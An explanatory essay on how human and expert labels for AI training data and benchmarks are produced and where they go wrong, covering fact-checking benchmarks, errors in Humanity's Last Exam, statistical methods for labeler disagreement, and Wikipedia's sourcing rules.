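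The instructions tell experts to mark a claim false only if evidence clearly contradicts it, and to mark everything else true, including ambiguous claims and claims on which experts legitimately disagree. This rule is fair for avoiding false accusations, but it would be dangerous as a definition of truth in training data. If a model invents a private conversation between two ministers, there may be no evidence against it, so it would be marked true. A model trained on such labels could be rewarded for making claims that nobody can check.

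DeepFact does the opposite and counts unsettled claims as unsupported. In one of its reports, an AI system described reinforcement learning as the most promising approach to scheduling construction projects under uncertainty. The specialist found no evidence that settled the matter, so the claim counted against the report. Under NewsBench's rule, the specialist would have called the claim true on the same evidence. A developer who merged the two datasets would train on contradictory labels, even if no expert had made a mistake.

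NewsBench's AI judge was much better at confirming true claims than at identifying false ones. The published averages imply that about half of the claims it called false were true according to the gold labels. The test claims seem to be unusually hard, since the judge called fewer than 5% of the claims in each of the four models' answers false. Senior fact-checkers also reviewed more than 200 claims that the judge had called false and experts had called true. They found that 60% were either false or meaningfully ambiguous. For example, one answer said that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile programme had expired when some remained. Wilde and colleagues treat the judge's verdict as defensible in both cases. By their own rule, though, an ambiguous claim should count as true, so the judge was right only about the false claims, where the experts had missed errors that a machine caught, as in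 DeepFact.

NewsBench has five authors, who all list Forum AI, the company that builds it, as an affiliation. Two also list a university. The company has an interest in showing that AI judges can apply expert standards. The low agreement on factual claims is easier to trust because it doesn't help the company's case. The standards for neutrality are harder to assess because Forum AI keeps the full decision procedure private.

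### Wrong answers in Humanity's Last Exam

Specialists also write the answer keys for some of the hardest tests of AI models. Humanity's Last Exam, which the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI released in 2025, has 2,500 questions from nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly professors, researchers and people with graduate degrees. Reviewers with graduate degrees in the relevant fields then checked the questions. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), published in *Nature*, describes each solution as "unambiguous and easily verifiable".

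However, an outside audit in 2025 found that published research directly contradicted about 30% of the exam's official answers to 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions. The research supported about 50% of the answers, and the other 20% depended on interpretation (Ríos, 2025, *About accuracy in Humanity’s Last Exam*). FutureHouse, an organisation that builds AI tools for science, carried out the audit with independent specialists and an AI agent that searches the scientific literature. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* gives the more exact figure of 29% for the contradicted answers and reports that FutureHouse released a smaller set of questions that it had vetted.

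The way the makers selected questions may explain much of this. A question went to human reviewers only if leading AI models failed to give the official answer. This filter removes easy questions, but it also favours questions with wrong official answers, because a model that answers them correctly is counted as failing. The makers logged more than 70,000 attempts to submit a question, and about 13,000 got through. If 5% of the attempts, or 3,500, had a wrong official answer and all of them passed the filter, they would make up 27% of the questions that got through. The 5% is only an illustration, and some attempts were probably repeats, but the filter can clearly turn a modest error rate into a large one. The makers also offered prizes of up to $5,000 a question, which gave contributors a reason to submit anything the models couldn't answer.

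Reviewers could have caught these errors, but they had little time. In *Humanity's Last Exam*, they didn't have to verify a full solution if doing so would take more than five minutes (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025). For questions designed to defeat the best AI models, this often meant that reviewers with the right degrees accepted the contributor's word without using their expertise to check the answer.

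After the exam's release, Phan and colleagues estimated that experts disagreed with the official answer to 15.4% of questions overall, and to about 18% in biology, chemistry and health. The 18% rises to 25% if a single dissenting expert is enough to count a question as disputed. So a good part of the gap between their estimate and FutureHouse's may come from how many experts have to object before an answer counts as wrong.

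Several groups have since tried to correct the exam. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed account in *HLE-Verified*, a project at the Chinese technology company Alibaba. Outside specialists judged each question, answer and explanation, and several AI models each attempted the question eight times. If a question seemed repairable, two teams of specialists independently proposed corrections. Alibaba's own experts then made the final decision on each question.

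Only 668 of the 2,500 questions passed unchanged. The team revised another 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain, often because it lacked the expertise to decide or because experts still disagreed. Some revisions fixed notation or a missing assumption, so the 73% of questions that didn't pass unchanged can't all be counted as having wrong answers. Eight leading models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on average on the corrected exam, and 30 to 40 points higher on items where the original question or answer had been wrong. Some of that increase could be circular, because models' answers helped to identify which questions needed repair. But it also suggests that models had lost points for correct answers on the original exam.

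The exam's makers now maintain their own corrected version, HLE-Rolling. Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, the exam's results page, describes a year of internal checks and feedback from outside experts before the version of 17 September 2026. That version also replaces some easy questions with harder ones, so a change in a model's score doesn't show how much the corrections mattered. FutureHouse and Alibaba could check the exam because its makers had published the questions and answers, but outsiders can't see the answer keys that specialists write for a laboratory's private training data.

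## Research on disagreement between labelers

NewsBench's specialists often disagreed about whether a claim was true, and the contractors who ranked InstructGPT's answers disagreed on more than a quarter of their comparisons. When several people label the same item, developers usually keep the majority's label. Whether that label is likely to be correct depends on why the others disagreed.

### Four causes of disagreement

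Suppose an AI model writes that it is safe to drink alcohol while taking paracetamol. Three labelers mark the claim true and two mark it false. This split could have at least four causes.

Labelers may disagree because one of them made a mistake, such as misreading a drug's name or pressing the wrong button. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe a labeler who gave the same useless answer, which only repeated the user's prompt, 47 out of 100 on one occasion and 1 on another. If mistakes are fairly rare and independent, taking the majority label will correct most of them, so that label is evidence of the truth.

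Some labelers may lack the knowledge needed to judge a claim. Heavy drinking makes paracetamol more likely to damage the liver, and a labeler who doesn't know this may see nothing wrong with a claim that the drug is safe for heavy drinkers. If the labelers who don't know guess, their guesses tend to cancel out, and those who do know determine the majority label. But if the uninformed labelers share a false belief, they can outvote the people who know better, and the majority label shows only that the belief is common.

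The wording may be ambiguous. "Drink alcohol" could mean a glass of wine, which is usually safe for a healthy adult on a normal dose, or a bottle of whisky, which isn't. Labelers who know the same facts can then disagree because they are answering different questions. The majority label shows which reading is more common. Wording can be unclear even when a large majority agrees. In an example from *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference* (2022), 82 of 100 people inferred an advance in electronics from an advance in technology, although technology includes much else.

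Finally, labelers may agree on what the claim means and how large the risk is but differ in their values, so that one person calls a small risk safe and another doesn't. The majority label then shows what this group finds acceptable. It would be evidence of a deeper truth about values only if such a truth exists and most labelers are good at recognising it. No developer has an answer key to test that.

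### When a majority is more reliable than one person

The French mathematician Condorcet worked out in 1785 when a majority is more reliable than its members. Assume that people choose between two answers, that they judge independently, and that each has the same probability p of being right. A majority of three is right if all three people are right or if exactly two are, which has the probability:

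p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

If each person is right 60% of the time, this is 0.216 + 0.432 = 0.648. The same reasoning gives the figures for larger groups:

| Each labeler is right | Majority of 3 is right | Majority of 11 is right | Majority of 101 is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of the time | 64.8% | about 75% | about 98% |
| 40% of the time | 35.2% | about 25% | about 2% |

Adding labelers makes the majority's answer more reliable if each labeler is right more than half the time, and less reliable if each is right less than half the time. A developer that hires more labelers without knowing whether they are right more than half the time could make its data worse.

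The labelers' average accuracy isn't enough to predict how accurate a majority vote will be, either. Suppose each labeler is right 70% of the time on four fifths of the claims and 20% of the time on the rest, which are popular misconceptions. Their average is still 60%. A majority of 11 gets about 92% of the ordinary claims right but only 1% of the misconceptions, compared with 20% for a single labeler. Its overall accuracy is 74%, and adding more labelers can't raise that above 80%.

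Pooling people's answers also requires a question with a right answer. Kucharski's *When is the 'ground truth' not quite the whole truth?* contrasts two cases. In 1907 the scientist Francis Galton reported that hundreds of people had guessed the weight of an ox at a livestock competition. Their average was 1,197 pounds, one pound below the true weight, which anyone could check on a scale. In GoEmotions, a dataset of 58,000 Reddit comments, labelers chose from 28 categories of emotion. Five people read the comment "Good because I've been waiting since September!" and gave five different answers. Approval became the official label although only two of the five had included it among their choices, because no other emotion got two votes. A model trained on such labels partly learns the researchers' rule for counting votes.

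### Estimating accuracy from agreement

A majority vote gives careless labelers as much weight as careful ones. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each person's error rates without knowing the right answers. They applied their method to anaesthetists' ratings of 45 patients' health before surgery. Researchers still use it to combine labels from crowd workers.

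The method assumes that every item has one true label, which nobody sees, and that every labeler has fixed error rates. A particular labeler might call 5% of true claims false and 20% of false claims true. The usual procedure is to:

1. take the majority answer as a first guess at each item's true label
2. compare each labeler's answers with these guesses to estimate her error rates
3. recalculate how probable each answer is for each item, giving more weight to labelers with low error rates
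4. repeat the second and third steps until the numbers stop changing

In the third step, the probability that an item belongs to category k is proportional to:

π × θ₁ × θ₂ × … × θⱼ

Here π is how common category k is, and each θ is the estimated probability that a labeler would give the label she gave if k were the true category. Multiplying the θs treats the labelers' errors as independent.

Weighting labelers by their accuracy can improve on majority voting. For example, a labeler who is right 90% of the time might disagree with two who are each right 60% of the time. The odds for her answer are 0.9 / 0.1 = 9, and the odds for theirs are (0.6 / 0.4)² = 2.25. If true and false claims are equally common, her answer is four times as likely to be right as theirs, although she would have lost the vote.

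But the method can fail badly when labelers believe the same myth. Suppose five labelers, A to E, each judge 100 claims, half of them true. Twenty of the claims involve a myth about children's medicines that A, B, C and D all believe, so those four get all 20 wrong and E gets them all right. On the other 80 claims, each labeler makes four careless errors, and no two labelers get the same claim wrong. To simplify the arithmetic, this example uses a single accuracy for each labeler instead of separate error rates for true and false claims.

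The majority is right about the 80 ordinary claims and wrong about the other 20. When the procedure compares each labeler with the majority, it gets their accuracies the wrong way round:

| Labeler | Real accuracy | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C and D (each) | 76% | 96% |
| E | 96% | 76% |

For each of the 20 claims, the estimated odds in favour of the false answer are (0.96 / 0.04)⁴ × (0.24 / 0.76), or about 105,000 to 1. The next round changes none of the answers, so the procedure stops. A simple vote would have produced the same false answers, but it would not have marked them as nearly certain or ranked the best labeler last. If only A and E label some later claim and they disagree, the estimated odds will be 7.6 to 1 in favour of A's answer.

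Known-answer checks wouldn't fix this, even if they revealed every labeler's real accuracy. The odds would still favour the myth, at (0.76 / 0.24)⁴ / (0.96 / 0.04), or about 4.2 to 1, because the method counts one shared error as four independent ones. If it counted A, B, C and D as a single source, the odds would be 7.6 to 1 in favour of the truth. So the developer has to find out what its labelers' errors have in common as well as how many errors they make. One option is to look for agreement among people who usually disagree, as Community Notes does.

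Even when labelers share no false belief, their labels alone can't show that they are mostly right. Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2023), in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, present software for the method whose default settings assume that each person has about a 60% chance of choosing the right category. They describe this as a weakly held belief, which enough data can override. The method can identify unusual labelers, but somebody has to assume beforehand that the typical labeler is mostly right, because a group that is right 76% of the time produces the same pattern of agreement as a group that is wrong 76% of the time.

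### Whether every item has one true label

Dawid and Skene's method also assumes that each item has a single correct label. Aroyo and Welty (2015), in *Truth Is a Lie*, call this assumption a myth and argue that, outside mathematics, "truth is entirely relative" and closely related to consensus. They base this argument on experiments in which people read medical sentences and chose the relation between two highlighted terms, such as "treats", "prevents" or "causes".

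Aroyo and Welty discuss two sentences for which labelers chose the relation between antibiotics and typhus. The first said that antibiotics are the first-line treatment for typhus, and everyone chose "treats". The second said that antibiotics were scarce during the Second World War, so people used the insecticide DDT to control the insects that spread typhus. Some labelers chose "treats" and others chose "prevents". A careful reader can infer that antibiotics treat typhus, since otherwise the shortage would not have mattered, but the sentence doesn't say so. Aroyo and Welty conclude that the disagreement is useful information about how clearly a sentence expresses a relation.

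Their alternative, crowd truth, keeps this information. About 15 people label each sentence, and each relation gets a score:

score = votes for the relation / √(sum of the squared votes for every relation)

If ten people choose "treats" and five choose "prevents", the scores are 10 / √125 = 0.89 and 5 / √125 = 0.45. A unanimous choice scores 1. Sentences without a clear winner then count for less when the developer trains or tests a model. Aroyo and Welty still attribute some disagreement to poor work. They set aside the least clear sentences and look for labelers who consistently disagree with the crowd on the rest. They say this identifies more than 90% of low-quality workers.

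They also found that medical experts were more likely than the crowd to mark relations that a sentence didn't state. One sentence stated only that a physician had been the first to identify the relationship between haemophilia and haemophilic arthropathy, a joint disease. The experts marked "causes" because they knew that haemophilia causes the arthropathy. The question was about the sentence, so the crowd's more literal reading was better. GopherCite's labelers faced the same conflict between what a passage stated and what they already knew.

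This example counts against Aroyo and Welty's wider claim. They write that the experts "knew the relation to be true", which means it was true however the crowd read the sentence. Their experiments are good evidence that a sentence can have several reasonable readings, but they don't show that a vote could change what causes joint disease or which drugs cure typhus.

In *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences* (2019), Pavlick and Kwiatkowski tested whether disagreement about readings is mostly carelessness that would disappear with enough labels. They took 500 pairs of short sentences from five existing datasets and showed each pair to 50 people, who moved a slider to say how likely the second sentence was if the first was true. After removing unreliable labelers and pairs with too few ratings, they had 496 pairs with an average of 39 ratings each.

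Pavlick and Kwiatkowski tested whether one bell curve or two better fit people's ratings of each sentence pair. One curve would suggest that people saw the same right answer and merely erred around it, while two would suggest that they fell into two camps. For each pair, the researchers set aside ten ratings, fitted curves to the rest, and checked which curves best predicted the ten. Most pairs showed a consensus around one answer, but 20% had a substantial second group. People disagreed, for instance, about whether swatting something has to be forceful.

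In a second experiment, people disagreed more when they had more context. The variance of their ratings rose from 0.34 for single words to 0.41 for whole sentences and 0.56 for full paragraphs. Given only the words, people generally agreed that boating may or may not involve a picnic. When they read a paragraph about boating on a particular canal, one group decided that it didn't involve a picnic, while a smaller group stayed neutral. Longer texts take more effort, which could explain some of the extra variance. But tired labelers should spread out around one answer rather than split into two groups, and the evidence of splitting was stronger for sentences and paragraphs than for single words.

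Labelers who check whether a quoted passage supports a claim are doing much the same task, so some of their disagreements will probably remain however many people the developer asks. The 20% figure isn't an estimate of what share of them will remain, because Pavlick and Kwiatkowski chose their pairs for variety.

The test has two limits as a guide to facts. In this field, an inference counts as correct if a typical reader would draw it, so people's judgments help determine the right answer, which isn't true of questions like the correct dose of a medicine. Labelers who all believe the same myth would also produce a single bell curve.

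### Choosing whose labels count

If labelers disagree because of their values, somebody has to decide whose values the model should follow. With majority voting, this choice goes unnoticed. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) proposes making it openly. The person building a system specifies a jury of, say, twelve people and how many seats each group should have. A model trained on each labeler's past ratings predicts how that person would rate a new comment. The system draws twelve labelers who fit those seats and averages their predicted ratings. It does this for 100 different draws and uses the median of the averages.

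Gordon and colleagues tested juries of labelers on 107,620 social media comments, each rated for toxicity by five people. They asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries and analysed 16 of the results. On average, a moderator's jury changed 13.6% of an ordinary classifier's decisions. The changes tended to affect more divisive comments, on which pairs of labelers disagreed 46.4% of the time, compared with 37.2% for the rest.

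For toxicity, this approach is clearly more open, since whether a joke is offensive may depend entirely on whom it offends. It is less clear whether representing a group also gives a jury authority over facts. Gordon and colleagues tested their approach only on toxicity, though they suggest it could help with medical decisions and cite a study of misinformation in which three professional fact-checkers all agreed on only half of the web pages.

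A jury of pharmacists would be a sensible choice for a question about doses. But if replacing conservative jurors with liberal ones changed the verdict on a dose, the developer should look for evidence instead of choosing between the juries. A practical problem is that the jurors never see the new item, so the model has to predict their answers from earlier ones. Someone's sense of what is insulting probably carries over from one comment to the next, but a pharmacist's answers about paracetamol are a much poorer guide to her answers about another drug, unless the model already has the pharmacological information.

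Munir and colleagues object to statistical methods that treat people as noisy sensors and their differences as errors to remove. They want datasets to show the variety of human experience instead of a single right answer. They also report that labelers in insecure jobs often give the answer they think the client wants, because disagreeing could cost them money.

The point about pay applies to facts as well as opinions. In the example of the five labelers, E's estimated accuracy was 76%. A platform that dismissed everyone below 80% would lose E, the only one who knew the truth about children's medicines, and she could have kept her job by repeating the myth. The remaining labels would agree more and contain even less evidence of the error.

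### Removing inconsistent labelers

People sometimes label items without having a view about them. Ghafouri and colleagues looked at two datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms, in which people had rated identical or similar items more than once. In PRISM, they found 44 cases where one person's scores for the same answer to the same prompt were at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They judged that the person had no real preference in 57% of these cases. For example, one labeler scored the same friendly chatbot reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. In another 32% of cases, the person seemed to have formed an opinion on the spot, based on what came to mind.

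PluriHarms asked 100 people how harmful various prompts were. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the highly inconsistent labelers, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half of the labelers rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on average, so the inconsistent ratings weren't random noise that would cancel out.

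This result concerns judgments of harm, not fact, and there was no answer key, so it can't show that the new majorities were better than the old ones. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing these labelers would improve a reward model. A labeler can also easily be consistent without good judgment, for example by rating every prompt 100.

Asking labelers the same factual question twice would help identify guesses. A labeler who guesses between true and false will contradict herself about half the time, but one who believes a myth will give the same wrong answer twice. Removing inconsistent labelers can therefore make the majority answer less accurate. Suppose that two of eleven labelers know the answer, three believe a myth, and six guess. The majority is right 34% of the time. Without the six guessers, it is always wrong, because the three who believe the myth outvote the two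 who know the answer.

### Whether a false belief is a perspective

Keeping disagreement in the data preserves the difference between a unanimous verdict and a vote of three to two, which a single label hides. A model trained only on single labels may not learn where people disagree. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski found that a leading language model of the time often predicted certainty where people were divided, and division where they agreed. They recommend testing how well models predict the full range of people's answers. In *Discipline and Label*, Smart, Wang and colleagues (2024) add a political reason for keeping disagreement: a small group at large technology companies and leading institutions often decides which labels are correct.

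The amount of paracetamol a child's liver can handle doesn't depend on who decides the labels. If four in five labelers believe that 25 milligrams per kilogram is a safe dose, a model that reflected labelers' views in proportion would recommend an overdose to four in five parents. Giving a false belief about a dose a share of the model's answers doesn't represent anyone's interests, even those of the people who hold it.

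Persistent disagreement between labelers doesn't prove that a question has several right answers. *The Extraordinary Failure of Complement Coercion Crowdsourcing* (2020) deals with sentences such as "she started the book", where the reader has to supply a missing activity such as reading. Labelers kept disagreeing about what followed from these sentences. The researchers didn't think the disagreement was mere noise, but they saw no use in training on it, because usually only one of the labels was correct.

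The developer can avoid much of this conflict by storing every label, with the labeler's reasons, while still training the model towards one dose. The stored labels would let someone discover later that E had been right. The developer can also teach the model the true fact, which may be useful, that many people believe a particular myth.

False beliefs don't deserve representation, but a developer must find out which beliefs are false before excluding them, and it often doesn't know why labelers disagree. For the claim about paracetamol and alcohol, the developer sees only a three-to-two vote. If it assumes that the minority is ignorant, it may discard the votes of people who knew about liver damage, or who reasonably took "drink alcohol" to mean heavy drinking. Treating both sides as valid perspectives may instead preserve a dangerous mistake.

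Follow-up tests can at least help identify why labelers disagree. Asking the same people again would expose many slips and guesses. Showing everyone the same drug reference would reduce disagreement that came from missing knowledge. DeepFact's specialists similarly accepted nearly all of the intended answers once the researchers explained them. Replacing "drink alcohol" with "drink one glass of wine" would remove the ambiguity. If people still disagreed, values would be a more likely explanation.

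None of these tests is conclusive. If a source is wrong, everyone may agree on its error. Extra context can also increase disagreement, as it did for Pavlick and Kwiatkowski. Aroyo and Welty warn that detailed instructions can produce agreement by forcing people to give answers they don't believe. In one project, the instructions led labelers to mark Monica Lewinsky as being in Washington based on a sentence saying she had gone elsewhere to get away from the city.

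Some developers now sort questions before anyone labels them. For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, a set of reward models from the company Skywork AI, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had AI models tag pairs of answers by how objective and how controversial the choice between them was. People checked and corrected the tags for the most trusted part of the data, and followed different instructions depending on the tag. They had to use a search engine if a task involved checking facts. The claim about paracetamol would be hard to tag because "safe" combines a fact about the liver with a view about acceptable risk. A developer could split it into two questions: how much a given amount of alcohol raises the risk of liver damage, and whether that risk is worth taking. The developer could then settle the first with medical evidence and put only the second to a jury.

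## Wikipedia: published sources in place of editors' beliefs

Majority votes and their refinements start from what each labeler believes, whereas Wikipedia's rules set editors' beliefs aside. Anyone can edit the encyclopedia, usually under a pseudonym, without proving any knowledge of the subject. If two editors disagree about the dose of a medicine, neither can settle it by claiming to be a doctor, because the other has no way to check. They have to ask which published sources give a dose and how good those sources are.

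AI developers have a stake in how well Wikipedia's sourcing rules work, since many of them train models on its text. DeepMind told GopherCite's labelers to assume Wikipedia was always correct, and Niwa and colleagues used Japanese Wikipedia's citations to help decide which websites to permit.

### Rules for writing about unfamiliar subjects

Under Wikipedia's verifiability policy, as it stood in April 2024, readers must be able to check that everything in an article comes from a reliable published source. An editor who is certain of a fact still cannot add it until such a source has published it. Quotations, and any claims that someone has challenged or is likely to challenge, need a citation to a source that states them explicitly.

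Suppose an editor wants to add a child's dose of paracetamol. The policy generally favours academic and peer-reviewed publications for medical claims. It accepts reputable newspapers for many purposes, such as reporting election results, but they are a poor source for a dose. It mostly rules out self-published websites, since anyone can set one up and claim to be an expert. A labeler who only checked quotations could accept the page "Fever in Children" because it contained the figure of 25 milligrams per kilogram, but a Wikipedia editor would also have to ask who published the page.

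Whoever adds or restores a claim must find a source for it. Other editors may delete an unsourced claim, or first mark it "citation needed" to give someone time to find a source. Once an editor has offered a source in good faith, anyone who removes the claim has to explain why, for example that the source is unreliable or doesn't contain the claim. NewsBench's default was the opposite, so an invented conversation between two ministers could count as true there, but any Wikipedia editor could delete it for lack of a source.

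Wikipedia's no original research policy also bars editors from drawing new conclusions, even from well-sourced facts. In the policy's example, an editor writes that the United Nations aims to keep the peace, "but" there have been 160 wars since its founding, which implies that it has failed. Writing instead that there have been "only" 160 wars implies that it has done rather well. The organization's aim and the number of wars may both be well sourced, but neither conclusion appears in the sources.

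If one source stated that small children break paracetamol down quickly and another stated that people need more of a drug that breaks down quickly, the same rule would stop an editor from combining them to conclude that children need a higher dose per kilogram. In this case the rule would block an argument that leads to an overdose, but it would also block a sound inference that no reliable source had published. Simple arithmetic is almost always acceptable, so an editor could multiply 14 by 15 to get a dose of 210 milligrams.

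Wikipedia sets a related limit on primary sources, such as a scientific paper in which researchers report their own experiment. Editors may use such a source only for statements that any educated person could verify in it without specialised knowledge. To include an interpretation, they need a secondary source, such as a review of many trials. In Goldman's terms, editors may make exoteric statements about a primary source but must leave esoteric ones to published experts.

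When reliable sources disagree, editors attribute each view to the people who hold it and, under the rule of due weight, give it space in proportion to its prominence in those sources. The beliefs of editors and the public don't count, so a wrong dose that most people think is safe should get no space unless reliable sources recommend it.

Jimmy Wales, one of Wikipedia's founders, offered a rough test. An editor should be able to support a majority view with standard reference texts, and to name prominent supporters of a significant minority view. The view of a tiny minority doesn't belong in Wikipedia even if it is true and an editor can prove it, except perhaps in a minor article.

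This rule can exclude important truths. In the early 1980s, the Australian researchers Barry Marshall and Robin Warren argued that a bacterium causes stomach ulcers, while most specialists blamed stress and acid. If Wikipedia had existed then, the rule would have required editors to give the idea little or no space. Marshall and Warren were right, and they won a Nobel Prize in 2005. But editors who couldn't judge the bacteriology could not have distinguished them from the many people who wrongly believe they have overturned a field. A novice was still more likely to be right by following the specialists, even though the specialists were wrong in this case.

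Finally, an exceptional claim needs several high-quality sources. The warning signs include a surprising claim that mainstream sources haven't covered and one that contradicts the prevailing view in medicine or science. The reasoning is the same as in Goldman's formula. Suppose a good source is 20 times as likely to publish a claim if it is true as if it is false. For an ordinary claim that starts at even odds, one source raises the probability to 95%. The table shows what happens to an exceptional claim that starts at 1%:

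| Sources that report the claim | Probability if the sources are independent | Probability if the later ones copied the first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 17% |
| 2 | 80% | 17% |
| 3 | 99% | 17% |

Counting sources therefore helps only if editors can tell whether each source researched the claim independently. Editors aren't allowed to cite Wikipedia itself or websites that copy it, which rules out the most obvious circular citations. They have a harder time spotting a journalist who took a fact from Wikipedia without saying so, or an article written by an AI model that learned the fact there.

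### The station bell

For years, Wikipedia's policy said that the threshold for including a claim was "verifiability, not truth". *Verifiability, and truth*, an essay by Wikipedia volunteers, explains that the phrase meant an editor's belief was no reason to add or remove a claim. Some editors took the phrase to mean that a claim could stay even if everyone knew it was false.

In November 2010, an anonymous editor complained on the talk page of Wikipedia's verifiability policy (*Verifiability/Archive 44*, 2010) that someone was using the phrase to defend an urban legend about why typists put two spaces after a full stop. Another editor, Nuujinn, replied with an example from the article on St. James Railway Station. According to one source, the station's bell was already there in the 1960s, but according to another, it arrived in 1992 as part of an art project. Nuujinn contacted the artist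 and learned that the second account was right. But removing the first account on that basis would have been original research, so both stayed in the article.

This seems absurd if, as is likely, Nuujinn is honest and the artist has a good memory, but other editors couldn't verify either. Someone who had invented the conversation could have posted the same message, and years later a reader who wondered about the bell would have had nothing to look up. If the artist had put the date on a personal website, editors could perhaps have cited that, because the policy lets people serve as sources on themselves within limits.

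An editor called Mangoe objected that editors have no duty to repeat their sources' mistakes, and said a call to the artist should be enough to decide between conflicting sources. In a worse case Mangoe had dealt with, an interviewer wrote that a prominent woman attended a school in Maryland, when she had gone to a school of the same name in Delaware. Other editors insisted on keeping the error because the source was "reliable". Mangoe had to track down and cite the woman's high school yearbook to get the error removed.

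The editors' underlying disagreement was about the purpose of verifiability. One said that truth had nothing to do with Wikipedia's purpose. Another, North8000, replied that the purpose was correct information and that verifiability was only a way to get it. North8000's view explains the rules better, because there would be little reason to prefer publishers that check their facts if correct information weren't the aim.

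Editors debated a new wording of the policy in Wikipedia's *verifiability rfc* (2011), a request for comment. One supporter thought it would leave less room to misinterpret the policy, or "pretend to misinterpret" it. Another accepted it as a compromise and hoped everyone would stay away from "the whole 'truth' thing" for a long time. By April 2024, the old phrase survived only in a footnote. Under the main text, a claim still needed a published source, but having one didn't guarantee it a place in an article, because editors could agree to leave it out.

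So while Nuujinn alone can't overrule a published source about the bell, the article's editors can agree that the date from the 1960s is doubtful and drop it. Wikipedia's *Verifiable but not false*, another volunteer essay, recommends leaving out known falsehoods, even if five reliable sources repeat them. Newspapers often repeat the same false claim in the first days of a big story, before later reports correct it.

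### How editors rate sources

Most of these rules depend on editors knowing which sources are reliable. Editors discuss doubtful sources on a public noticeboard, and can take a major dispute to a request for comment, which any editor may join. An experienced editor then writes a decision, and is supposed to judge the arguments by Wikipedia's policies instead of just counting votes.

Some sources kept coming up, so in 2018 editors of the English Wikipedia began to collect the outcomes in the perennial sources list. It covers several hundred sources and sorts them into five main categories:

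| Category | What it means for editors | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Generally reliable | The source has a reputation for checking facts | CNN, *The Wall Street Journal*, Al Jazeera |
| Marginally reliable | Editors disagree, or the answer depends on the case | *National Review*, Salon, *China Daily* |
| Generally unreliable | Editors should normally avoid it | The Daily Wire, The Federalist, Daily Kos |
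| Deprecated | Editors may use it only in rare cases, such as for plain facts about itself | *Daily Mail*, Newsmax, Occupy Democrats |
| Blacklisted | The software blocks links to it because of persistent abuse | Infowars, Natural News |

These ratings are starting points, so a claim from a generally reliable source can still be wrong for a particular article. Ratings can vary by subject and date. Editors consider the *New York Post* marginal on entertainment and unreliable on most other subjects. They rate the technology site CNET reliable until October 2020, doubtful for two years after a new owner took over, and unreliable from November 2022, when it began to publish AI-written articles full of errors. By contrast, Niwa and colleagues approved a whole website at a time.

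The *Daily Mail*, a British tabloid, was the first source that editors deprecated. In February 2017, they decided to stop using it in most cases, citing poor fact-checking, sensationalism and fabricated stories. Opponents replied that it was reliable on some subjects and might have been more reliable in the past. *The Times* of London argued in an editorial that the editors seemed to be motivated less by concern for accuracy than by dislike of the *Daily Mail*'s opinions. Editors confirmed the decision in 2018.

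Editors took much longer to reach a decision on Fox News. In 2010, they decided that it was politically biased but generally reliable. In 2020, they withdrew the "generally reliable" rating for its coverage of politics and science, partly because it had played down the COVID-19 pandemic and reported on nonexistent "no-go zones" for non-Muslims in British cities. In 2022, they settled on "marginally reliable" for those subjects, and by June 2024 the rating was "generally unreliable". By 2022, more than 100 editors had written hundreds of thousands of words in the debate. Much of the argument was about the difference between bias and unreliability, since a news outlet can choose its stories for political reasons and still get its facts right.

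Wikipedia's editors rate the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, differently depending on the topic. In 2024, after a two-month debate among 120 editors, they rated it generally unreliable on the Israeli–Palestinian conflict, including on when criticism of Israel is antisemitic. They kept its rating as generally reliable on hate groups and extremism in the United States. They also judged its database of hate symbols reliable on whether a symbol exists, but not on more complicated matters such as the symbol's history.

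The administrator who assessed the discussion wrote that the ADL acted as a "pro-Israeli advocacy group" and had published misinformation that it never retracted. The ADL and more than 40 Jewish organisations criticised the decision, which the ADL called part of a campaign to delegitimise it. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs the website, replied that it doesn't intervene in such decisions.

In these cases, the editors relied on much the same evidence that Goldman recommends to novices. They looked at track records, especially whether a publisher corrected its mistakes, and at interests, such as the ADL's advocacy. A layperson can often judge these things. For example, a reader can find out whether a newspaper retracted a medical story without knowing any medicine, though it may take an expert to notice that the newspaper should have retracted it.

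But Levy's objection also applies here. A source's reputation is mostly what other publications have written about it, and the policy explicitly marks down sources that others widely consider extremist or promotional. So editors need to trust some sources before they can rate the rest, and if those first sources share a blind spot, the ratings may have it too. NewsBench's experts reached a different verdict on Al Jazeera, so even careful people who write down their reasons can disagree.

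### The charge of political bias

American conservatives have attacked the list as a blacklist. Olohan (2025) makes the charge in *Wikipedia Co-Founder Jimmy Wales Defends Blacklist Previously Exposed by MRC*, written for the Media Research Center, a conservative group that monitors the press. He says Wales admitted that Wikipedia depends on established media but played down its exclusion of right-leaning outlets. The House Oversight Committee has also opened an investigation into alleged bias and manipulation on Wikipedia, according to NewsRadio 630 WLAP's *Wikipedia Blocks Co-Founder Larry Sanger After Bias Reform Campaign* (2026).

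Hoft (2026) reports in *Wikipedia Prohibits Content From 97% of Conservative News Websites* that Wikipedia allowed 2 of 75 right-leaning outlets and 37 of 75 left-leaning ones. Hoft runs The Gateway Pundit, a site that Wikipedia's editors have deprecated, and he chose which outlets to compare. He also seems to count partial restrictions as bans, since he mentions that editors might still accept the *New York Post*'s entertainment coverage.

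Even a fair count couldn't show why the two sides' ratings differ. Editors might be stricter with conservative outlets, or those outlets might publish more false stories, or both. Researchers could test this by drawing a random sample of factual claims from each outlet and having people check them without knowing where they came from. If editors rated conservative outlets worse than liberal ones with the same error rate, that would be good evidence of bias.

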